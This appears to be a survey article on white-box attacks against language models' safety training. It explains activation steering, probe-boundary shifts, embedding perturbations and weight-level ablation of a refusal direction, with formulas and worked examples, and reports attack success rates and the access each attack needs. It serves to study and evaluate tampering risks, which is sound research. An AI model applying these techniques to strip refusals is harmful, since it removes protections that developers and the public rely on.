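# White-box manipulation of language models: attacks on weights and activations, and the access they need

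## Model internals and levels of access

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, a few characters at a time. Billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training, determine what it produces. Developers train most public models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Someone who can only type messages has to get past a refusal by finding wording that the training did not cover. An attacker with access to the model itself can instead change the weights, or the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it runs, and may then get an answer to a plainly worded request. Researchers call such changes tampering, or white-box manipulation. Engineers call a system a white box if they can inspect and change what is inside it, and a black box if they can only give it inputs and collect outputs.

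Tampering matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best of these models trail closed ones by only several months, according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test suite for tampering attacks and defences. The leading closed-model developers have begun to warn that their systems may be crossing thresholds of dangerous capability.

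### One request through a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta used in many tampering experiments, has about 8 billion parameters.

A tokeniser first splits the text of a request into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For each token, the model looks up one row of a table to get the token's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. From then on it works only with such lists, called vectors, one for each token position.

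Each vector then passes through 32 layers. It behaves like a running total, and researchers call it the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in:

x ← x + Attention(x, earlier positions)

x ← x + FeedForward(x)

The blocks first rescale their input, which doesn't affect the argument. Attention moves information between positions. For example, at the word "it", an attention block scores the earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into proportions, and adds information from those positions in those proportions. The feed-forward block handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to 4,096 numbers.

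The design is easy to interfere with because each block adds its output to a running total. That output stays in the total, and every later block takes it as input unless something cancels it on the way. Someone who adds a vector at layer 12 is doing what the blocks do, and the later layers process the sum as usual.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

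pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 2 and "Here" with a logit of 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 88% and 12%. At T = 2 they are 73% and 27%, and at T = 0.5 they are 98% and 2%. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then repeats the computation for the next token. Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

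The embedding table and those matrices are weights. The vectors in the residual stream, the attention proportions and the numbers inside the feed-forward blocks are activations. Weights are the same for every request, while activations exist only for the current request. A change to the weights therefore affects everyone who uses that copy of the model until someone reverses it. Changing the activations requires intervening in the computation each time it runs.

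### Where refusal comes from

The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the usual training sequence in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The developer first trains the network to predict the next token in a huge amount of internet text. The resulting base model has a wide range of abilities, some of them harmful. The developer then trains it further on a much smaller set of ideal replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare replies, and a separate network learns to predict which ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards replies that this network scores highly. If the ideal and preferred replies to dangerous requests are refusals, the model learns to refuse them.

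In the two-token example, safety training raises the logit of "Sorry" after a harmful request. It does this by adjusting the same weights that hold the model's other capabilities, without adding a separate refusal component that a developer could lock. Making a harmful reply less likely does not by itself delete the knowledge behind it. NIST warns that attackers can target these training interventions to recover harmful capabilities.

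Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that developers supplement safety training with filters on inputs and outputs, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard. Because a filter is a separate program from the model, a company that hosts the model can insist on running it, but a person with their own copy of the weights can leave it out. That person's copy then has only the safeguards that training put into the model.

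### What counts as tampering

Hossain and colleagues define tampering as modification of a model's weights or latent representations (activations). They take the definition from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which compares six tampering attacks with five "input-space" attacks, which change only the prompt. The tampering attacks perturb embeddings or deeper activations, delete weights that look unimportant (pruning), or fine-tune the model in several ways. Hossain and colleagues also count unintentional changes as tampering, such as when a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless task and accidentally weakens its refusals.

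Whether an attack counts as tampering or a prompt attack depends on what the attacker changes, even if the attacker also reads the model's internals. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known prompt attack, uses gradients to decide which tokens to swap in a string at the end of the prompt. A gradient is a set of derivatives that show, for each input number, how much a small change would raise or lower the chance of a chosen output, such as a reply that opens with agreement. Computing gradients requires the weights, so the search needs white-box access, but it produces text that anyone could paste into a chat window. Che and colleagues classify it as an input-space attack, and the same reasoning applies to searches that read activations to find a better prompt.

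This distinction matters in practice because NIST observes that strings found on one model can work on others, whereas altering a weight matrix does not affect a model on someone else's server. Attackers can therefore use open-weight models to develop prompt attacks on closed ones. Embedding attacks are harder to classify. They replace the vectors at the bottom of the network with arbitrary ones that match no token. They resemble prompt attacks because they act at the input, but both groups class them as tampering because no typed message could produce those vectors and embeddings are the first activations the model computes.

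An earlier survey of 129 papers, *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), drew the boundary differently. It divided what it called model manipulation into decoding, activation and fine-tuning attacks. Decoding attacks adjust the temperature and other sampling settings. The survey reports work on open models in which changing these settings alone raised the attack success rate from 9% to above 95%. However, decoding attacks do not change the weights or how the model computes its activations, so they fall outside tampering in the stricter sense. The survey also classed some automatic prompt optimisation as activation attacks, which does not fit well with the definition that later work settled on.

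### Six levels of access

Writers on AI evaluation usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they disagree about where fine-tuning belongs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) lists fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" category, next to source code and company documents. NIST groups public fine-tuning services with downloadable weights, as two forms of "model control". For tampering, it is clearer to name the specific actions a person can take than to use these categories.

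| Access | Attacks it permits | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompt attacks, including repeated tries and strings found on another model. No tampering. | Anyone with an account |
| Output probabilities and sampling settings | Also sampling attacks and prompt searches that use the probabilities as a guide. Still no tampering. | Some programming-interface customers; some outside evaluators |
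| Hosted fine-tuning | Retraining that weakens refusals, within whatever checks the provider applies to the data and the result | Customers of providers that sell the service |
| Run-time access to activations | With reading alone, prompt searches that use internal signals. With writing, steering vectors, directional ablation and other changes to activations. | The developer's researchers; a few outside evaluators; anyone running an open-weight model |
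| A full copy of the weights | All the model-level attacks above, plus direct weight edits, pruning and fine-tuning with any data or objective, with no provider's filter in the way | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone; after a theft, the thief |
| Write access to a copy that other people use | Weight changes that reach those people without their knowledge, such as hidden triggers or targeted damage | Authorised staff of the developer or host; an attacker only after a breach or a supply-chain compromise |

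The rows are not strictly ordered by level of access. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change weights without seeing them, while an evaluator with read-only activations can observe much of a model's internal activity without being able to change it. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues split the activation row, counting permission to observe activations as grey-box access and permission to change them as white-box access. They also describe arrangements in which an evaluator works on a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Such arrangements are still rare, and outside evaluators often get only text access.

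Output probabilities can reveal information about a model's internals. A language model computes its logits by multiplying a residual-stream vector by a fixed matrix, so across many queries the logits vary in only as many independent directions as that vector has numbers. Researchers used this to recover the previously unknown width of production models (the length of that vector), along with the final matrix up to certain symmetries. NIST lists this result under model extraction. Knowing the width of the stream does not let anyone tamper with it, but the attack helps explain why providers limit the probabilities they return.

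An attacker with write access to a shared copy of a model can harm other people, who use the altered model believing it is the original. In the table's other rows, the attacker is normally the person who will use the altered model. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, an entry in its material on threats to machine learning, lists the routes for such an attack: compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials or weak isolation, and tampering while engineers build or package the model. RAND rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequences as high.

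### Measuring an attack

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack produces the unwanted behaviour. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version of it roughly as follows, for n requests with up to K attempts at each:

ASR = (number of requests with at least one success in K attempts) / n

That line involves two choices that are easy to miss: who decides what counts as a success, and how large K is. Either can change the result by more than the effect the study set out to measure.

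An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight prompt attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests per model. One attack, which translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. When another language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing, the count fell to 4 (2.7%). The researchers examined 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Stricter judges can also give different results. An attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction succeeded in 0 of 150 cases according to a trained classifier, but in 56 according to the language-model judge. Without human labels for the individual replies, nobody can tell which of those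 two judges was wrong.

If each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the unaltered harmful requests 100 times each, at a common default temperature. Without any attack, the success rate reached 100% when measured by refusal phrases and 50% when measured by the stricter judge, although some outputs were incoherent or unrelated. A tampering study that samples its altered model many times should sample the original model equally often.

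The stricter criteria come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who built a set of 313 forbidden requests and an automatic judge to go with it. The judge marks whether the reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

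A refusal gets 0, and so does a reply that complies but says nothing useful. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. To check the judge, Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 replies. Matching refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.01. This is good evidence that the score matches human opinion, at least for the prompt attacks and models of 2024.

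A reply can be detailed, confident and wrong, so evaluations need a capability score alongside the harmfulness score, typically accuracy on exam-style questions with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines the tax as the fraction of baseline accuracy lost to an attack, counting only questions the model answers under attack. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly before the attack and 60% after it, the tax is 25%.

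The capability loss from prompt attacks has been shrinking. Souly and colleagues found that the attacks best at overcoming refusals also tended to make models less competent. They saw this in a model without safety training and in GPT-4o answering harmless exam questions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the comparison at Anthropic with newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, and the more capable Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%.

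A careless change to the weights can also degrade the model on every request, including harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, choosing training settings only to maximize its StrongREJECT score. The model became very compliant, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%, where blind guessing would score roughly 10%. They therefore call a model successfully tampered only if it complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities. In practice, they report the most harmful result that lowers the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value, so Qwen3-8B would have to stay above about 53%. MMLU-Pro is a fairly good proxy for other benchmarks. When it fell by 10% or more, tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by as much in 79–89%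 of cases.

There is a reasonable argument for still counting the broken Qwen3-8B as a success. Qi and colleagues respond to the complaint that jailbroken models give naive, impractical bomb-making advice by arguing that the guardrail is a security property in its own right. If an attacker can break it, they argue, security has failed regardless of how useful the advice is, and the same weakness will matter more in a stronger model. That seems right as a reason to study guardrails. A plain success rate is a fair measure of a guardrail but a poor estimate of how much help an attacker would get.

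Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge instead of teaching refusal. Here the capability score on the forbidden subject becomes the measure of harm, and an attack succeeds by raising it. Che and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing earns 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70% before unlearning and between 24% and 32% after each of eight methods. A general capability score is necessary here too, because two of the eight methods left models that often struggled to write fluently. A low biology score from either could reflect broad damage as easily as forgotten biology.

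## Shifting activations while the model runs

The simplest way to tamper with a running model is to add a vector to its residual stream, though choosing the vector is difficult.

### The difference-in-means direction

The usual method needs two sets of prompts, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. A researcher runs both sets through the model and records the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the prompt. The difference-in-means direction is then:

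v = mean(activations on the first set) − mean(activations on the second set)

Prompts differ in topic, length and wording, but most of those differences average out over a hundred or so prompts, so v mainly captures what consistently separates the two sets. To steer the model, the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + λv, where λ sets the strength and the sign. If the first set contains the refused requests, a positive λ pushes the model towards refusing and a negative λ towards answering. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets out two tests of whether a direction controls a behaviour. Adding the direction should induce the behaviour, and removing the activation's component along it should suppress the behaviour.

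Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that refused requests averaged (2, 3) and answered requests (1, 1). Then v = (1, 2), which has length √5, or about 2.24. A simple classifier would draw a line at right angles to v through the midpoint of the two means, (1.5, 2). Points on that line satisfy:

x₁ + 2x₂ = 5.5

Points with a higher total are on the refusal side. A new request with the activation (2.5, 3) has a total of 8.5, which is 3 more than the total on the line, so its distance from the line is 3/√5, or about 1.34. The shortest path to the line is along −v. Setting λ = −0.6 moves the activation onto the line, at (1.9, 1.8), and λ = −1 moves it to (1.5, 1), about 0.89 past the line.

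This line is a researcher's estimate of where the later layers start to behave differently, not a feature of the model itself. An attack that relies on it is only as good as the estimate.

### Pushing activations past the boundary

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, treated the suppression of refusal as an attack on a classifier of this kind. At each layer they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the activation whether the model will refuse. The probe's score is φ(h) = w·h + b. Because w has length 1, the score is the signed distance to the boundary, which was 1.34 in the example. The attack changes the activation as follows:

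h ← h − (φ(h) + m)w

With m = 0, the activation lands on the boundary, where the probe favours neither outcome. A positive m moves it past the boundary into the region of answered requests. An automated search uses trial replies to choose which layers to alter and how large to make m.

Piras and colleagues describe directional ablation, which removes the activation's whole component along the difference-in-means direction, as the m = 0 case. This holds for a boundary through the origin, because the probe in their derivation has no offset b. In the two-number example, the line through the origin is 3.80 away from (2.5, 3), well past the halfway line. In a real model, the boundary through the origin could fall on either side of the point where behaviour changes, which may partly explain why ablation works so unevenly.

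On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, ablation succeeded on 1.8% of requests with Llama 2 7B and 87.4% with Qwen2.5-32B. Across 15 models it averaged about 47%, against 88% for the version of the new attack that repositions every token's activation. With one of the 15, a Mistral model that its developers had specifically trained to resist harmful internal states, ablation succeeded on 8.8% of requests and the new attack on 80.5%. A simpler version, which computes the shift once at the end of the prompt and adds the same vector at every token, scored higher still on all 15 models.

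Some of this advantage could have come from the search, which most of the older methods did not use. Piras and colleagues therefore tuned those methods on the same validation data, for four models on which the older attacks already did fairly well. The new attack still did better, averaging 91% against 80% for the best older attack, which had already used a search of about the same size.

The attack also makes models less capable. Under the simpler version, four of the 15 models lost more than a tenth of their score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 84.6% to 72.5%. These four results would probably not count as full successes under Hossain and colleagues' limit of a tenth, though that limit applies to a related test, MMLU-Pro. Intervening more strongly can also make the attack less effective. When Piras and colleagues used a larger m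 on Llama 2 7B, the attack's success rate dropped from 87% to 28%, and accuracy on a set of science questions halved.

### Perturbed embeddings and inner layers

Averaging activations takes little compute, but it changes the model's behavior only in a general way. An attacker who can compute gradients can search for a perturbation that produces one particular output.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control this gives. Fort added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first a tokens and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model produced a random string of t tokens exactly. The longest string that worked half the time grew in proportion to the number of embeddings under attack:

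t_max = κa

For Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, κ was about 120, so changing a single token's embedding could control roughly the next 120 tokens. Fort also tried swapping ordinary tokens in the smallest Pythia model. Controlling one output token took about eight input tokens that way, compared with about a twenty-fourth of an embedding by changing embeddings.

Most of that difference comes from the amount of information in each input. A token is one choice out of about 50,000, or 16 bits, while an embedding in that model holds 512 numbers of 16 bits each. Per bit of input, the two attacks came within a factor of two of each other. Embedding attacks therefore seem to be powerful because they give the attacker more bits to set, not because the model handles embeddings badly. The Pythia models had no safety training, so the results concern control over text in general, not refusal. Fort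 also noted that outsiders might reach this layer through models that insert encoded images among the text embeddings, or through retrieval systems that do the same with encoded documents.

*Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) applied the idea to safety training and unlearning. It keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly updates the input embeddings e:

e ← e − α · sign(∂L/∂e)

The loss L is low when the model gives a high probability to the reply the attacker wants, and α is the step size. The attack does not limit how far the embeddings can move.

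Later work needed less access or smaller changes. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) perturbed the embeddings of high-risk words in a deployed model and found a suitable perturbation size by search, without gradients. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) changed embeddings to push a model towards safe replies instead. Its changes were so small that every altered embedding was still closest to its original token, so converting the embeddings back into text would give the original prompt.

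In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), Gu, Huang and colleagues found that small shifts in the inner activations of safety-trained models could bring back unsafe replies. They located sensitive directions by measuring how much a shift lowered the probability of the model's original reply. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes along each direction. Some of the most sharply curved directions reverse safety-trained behaviour, even though nobody optimised them to produce a harmful answer.

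### Activations from another run

Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Surgery*, wrote a harmless twin of each harmful request, changing as few words as possible, and recorded the model's activations on it. They then ran the harmful request and, at its last token, replaced the activations that differed most from the twin's. They did this one layer at a time because replacing all the layers at once with precomputed values would have ignored how the earlier replacements affected later layers. The method used neither averages nor gradients.

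Under this attack, Llama 4 Scout gave usable answers to 32.8% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 7.1% without it. The researchers checked the best candidate answers by hand, which is a stricter test than most. The comparison still favours the attack, because they kept the best of 32 settings for each request but took only one reply from the unaltered model. In the cyberattack category, trying up to three harmless twins per request raised the success rate from 39.8% to 69.1%. The model answers the harmless twin if the method replaces too much, and refuses if it replaces too little.

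These attacks need different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker reads | What the attacker writes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means steering | Activations on two sets of prompts | One vector, added at one or more layers |
| Crossing a probe's boundary | Activations at every layer, whether the model refused each prompt, and trial replies | A shift at several layers, at every token |
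| Gradient attack on embeddings | Gradients, which require the weights | Embeddings of some input tokens |
| Embedding search without gradients | Replies | Embeddings of selected input tokens |
| Gradient attack on inner layers | Gradients | Activations at the chosen layers |
| Activation replacement | Activations on two matched prompts | Some of the numbers at the last prompt token, layer by layer |

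The search without gradients needs the least access. A service that let customers submit embeddings instead of text could be vulnerable to it even if it kept its other internals private.

### Harm from benign steering

Developers also steer their own models, for instance to make them more open or less prone to flattery. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited such vectors on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They built each vector by averaging the difference in activations between multiple-choice answers that showed a trait and answers that did not. None of the traits was refusal. They then sent the steered models 100 harmful requests, both plainly worded and inside two simple prompt attacks. One attack forbade apologies and disclaimers, and the other made the model begin with a set sentence.

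Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests. When combined with a prompt attack, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. The direction of the change was sometimes hard to guess from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks easier, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them harder.

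Li and colleagues explain this by the angle between each steering vector and a refusal direction, which they computed as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, the angle accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much a vector changed the success rate of the set-sentence attack. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction weakened refusal. They found no relationship in the smallest model.

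Yet removing the overlap did much less than that correlation suggests. When Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average effect on attack success shrank by only 15–25% in the five larger models. They attribute this to refusal occupying more than one direction, or to later layers rebuilding the missing component. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one, the angle between a steering vector and the refusal direction is more useful for identifying a safety risk than for fixing it. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) therefore uses optimisation to learn the harmful component, seeking a direction that can be removed to keep the model safe without disabling the steering.

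The audit also concludes that larger models are more susceptible, but its averages only partly support this. Under the set-sentence attack, the mean change in the Qwen models rose from 1.4 points at 3 billion parameters to 20.6 at 14 billion, then fell to 12.7 at 32 billion.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the developer steers the model and the attacker, who has no white-box access, can only send prompts. They built one steering vector to encourage compliance, using harmless instructions paired with refusing and complying replies. They built the other to encourage output in JSON, a common data format, using prompts with and without a request for JSON.

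Both vectors worked as intended. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B, but it also raised the success rate of 400 plainly worded harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. Compliance steering raised that success rate from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B. This added risk could bring little benefit, because the unsteered Llama 3 had refused only 2% of harmless requests. Steering also helped an automated attack that rewrites prompts. The attack's success rate against Llama 2 rose from 77% to 95% with compliance steering and to about 89% with JSON steering.

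A formatting vector can weaken refusal because refusal depends heavily on how a reply begins. In the earlier two-token example, a small shift in logits from "Sorry" to "Here" changes the first word, and the model then continues from that word. Xiong and colleagues found that steering altered the next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens of the reply. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), steering only the first token position of a reply was enough to make Llama 3 8B refuse a harmless request, which supports the same account. Xiong and colleagues also plotted activations in two dimensions and found that about 60% of steered harmful requests fell among the harmless ones, but this is weaker evidence because the plotting method distorts distances.

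The risk does not depend on which trait is steered. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusal. It also cites a vector that pushed a model towards writing insecure code and led it to give harmful replies to unrelated questions. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers test the steered model for safety before release and whenever they change the vector or its strength.

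### Diffusion language models

Most language models write one token at a time, but a masked diffusion model starts with a reply made of blanks and fills them in over several steps, working on many positions at once. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, computed a difference-in-means direction for three such models and projected it out of the activations at every layer, position and step. In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, refusals of harmful requests fell from 97% to 0%, and the share of replies that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 99% to 16%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the prompt attack described earlier, barely changed either figure.

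Diffusion models give an attacker more places to find the direction. In an ordinary model, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the formatting tokens before a user's request have the same activations whatever the request is, and their difference in means is zero. In a diffusion model, those tokens can draw on the whole prompt, and directions taken from them worked almost as well as directions taken from the end. Interventions in the first few steps had most of the effect, much as the first few words do in an ordinary model.

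A direction found with English prompts also worked on Chinese ones, and vice versa. The same direction had no effect on Llama 3 8B, which Shnaidman and colleagues attribute to the difference in architecture. That conclusion needs a further control, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same coordinates. A direction might also fail to transfer between two ordinary models.

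### Where steering fails or degrades the text

Too much steering ruins the output. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) scored 22,400 steered texts per model for fluency. Fluency held up to about 0.4 of the tested range of strengths, then collapsed. The intended concept also appeared most often at about that point. Standard benchmarks can miss the damage, since *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that losses of coherence did not track scores for knowledge or fluency. Those losses came sooner when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that both coherence and the steering effect declined as vectors for more traits were combined.

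Steering towards refusal can also harm answers to harmless prompts. *PatchBench* (2026) found that this harm was noticeable when a refusal vector was left on for every request.

Even at a sensible strength, the same steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which some prompts responded strongly, others hardly at all, and some in the wrong direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures by their geometry. The most common type made up 30–90% of failures, depending on the family of concepts, and occurred when the prompt's activation already pointed away from the steering direction. A further 10–27% occurred where small perturbations had large, erratic effects on later layers.

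When steering fails, the cause may be the choice of vector more than the model's resistance. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), a vector for harmful compliance raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to only 13%, even at the highest strength. Piras and colleagues reached 93% on a model of the same family and size. The two studies used different requests and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 80 points.

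Models occasionally recover from steering without intervention. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and looked for replies that broke off, admitted a mistake and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. The researchers traced part of the behaviour to 26 internal features, and switching these off cut the rate of repeated attempts by a quarter. An attacker who can write to activations could presumably switch off the same features.

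## Removing the refusal direction from the weights

Directional ablation, popularly called abliteration, can suppress refusal through one lasting change to the weights, after which the model runs without any special software.

### The projection

The attacker starts with a refusal direction, usually the difference in means from the previous section, and divides it by its length to get a unit vector r. If part of the model outputs a vector x, the dot product r·x measures how much of x lies along r. Ablation subtracts exactly that much:

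x ← x − r(r·x)

Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then r·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part of x along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along r. The part of x at right angles to r is unchanged. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, ablation removes one and leaves the other 4,095.

The same subtraction can go into the weights. The last step of each attention or feed-forward block multiplies some internal vector u by a matrix W, so the block's output is x = Wu. The attacker replaces the matrix:

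W ← W − r rᵀW

Here r rᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is rᵢrⱼ. The edited matrix turns every input u into the ablated output, Wu − r(r·Wu). For example, let W have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), so that it turns u = (1, 0) into the vector (2, 1) from above. The edited matrix then has the rows (0.8, −0.48) and (−0.6, 0.36). It turns (1, 0) into (0.8, −0.6) and (3, −1) into (2.88, −2.16), and neither output has a component along r.

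The attacker edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding table, so that none of them writes anything along the refusal direction r. Later blocks therefore never receive that signal. The method needs a few hundred prompts to estimate r, but no training or gradients.

### Thirteen models and three assumptions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction whose removal suppressed refusal of harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

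The models lost little capability. The main exception was on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) reports drops of 3.0 to 8.3 points on that test across seven models. Ablation doesn't make a model more capable either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which ablation raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score on a security task only from 46% to 50%.

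Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, spell out three assumptions behind the method:

- The attacker knows every matrix that writes to the residual stream. A matrix that the attacker misses can put the component back.
- The stream is a single channel, to which each block simply adds its output.
- One direction is enough to carry refusal.

An ordinary transformer has a single residual stream and a short, known list of matrices that write to it, so nobody had much reason to question either point in 2024. Whether one direction is enough to capture refusal is an empirical question, and the uneven results of ablation across the 15 models that Piras and colleagues tested leave room for doubt.

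### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages. They adjusted a random vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also required that removing it leave replies to harmless requests almost unchanged. They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone contains every direction of the form:

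r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other. With two of them, the cone is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. If every vector in that region controls refusal, the model has infinitely many refusal directions.

The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective, though the decline was slower in larger models.

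A cone does not prove that a model has several separate refusal mechanisms. If r and v are at right angles, removing v from an activation x leaves r·x unchanged at that layer. But the altered activation then passes through later, non-linear layers, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one such direction also weakened the other in those layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the angle between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

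The researchers trained several directions to meet this condition approximately. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together suppressed refusal more than removing the difference in means did. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not improve suppression in this way. This is fairly good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. It is weaker, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because they trained every direction towards the same example answers, which they had produced by ablating the difference in means.

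Ablating more directions helps an attacker on average, but not on every model. Piras and colleagues compared the methods at their default settings. Ablating several directions, each taken from a different cluster of activations on harmful requests, succeeded on about 63% of requests, against 47% for the single difference in means, but did worse on five of the 15 models. A single direction from Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search succeeded on only about 26%, although such directions had roughly matched the difference in means in Wollschläger and colleagues' own tests.

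Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether the way a model refuses depends on its reason for refusing. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and requests that treated the model as a person. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

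Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, however. In Gemma 2 9B, each one raised the refusal rate above 90% on both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording. A direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and one from safety refusals produced refusals that mentioned harm and illegality.

Removing the directions had less uniform effects. On a test pool that covered all 11 categories, removing the best category-specific direction stopped 14% of Gemma's refusals, and none of the other ten stopped more than 4%. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81%. Removing directions computed from the same mixture stopped 70% of refusals in Llama 3 8B and 87% in an older Qwen model. One direction may therefore be enough if the attacker estimates it from sufficiently varied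 refusals.

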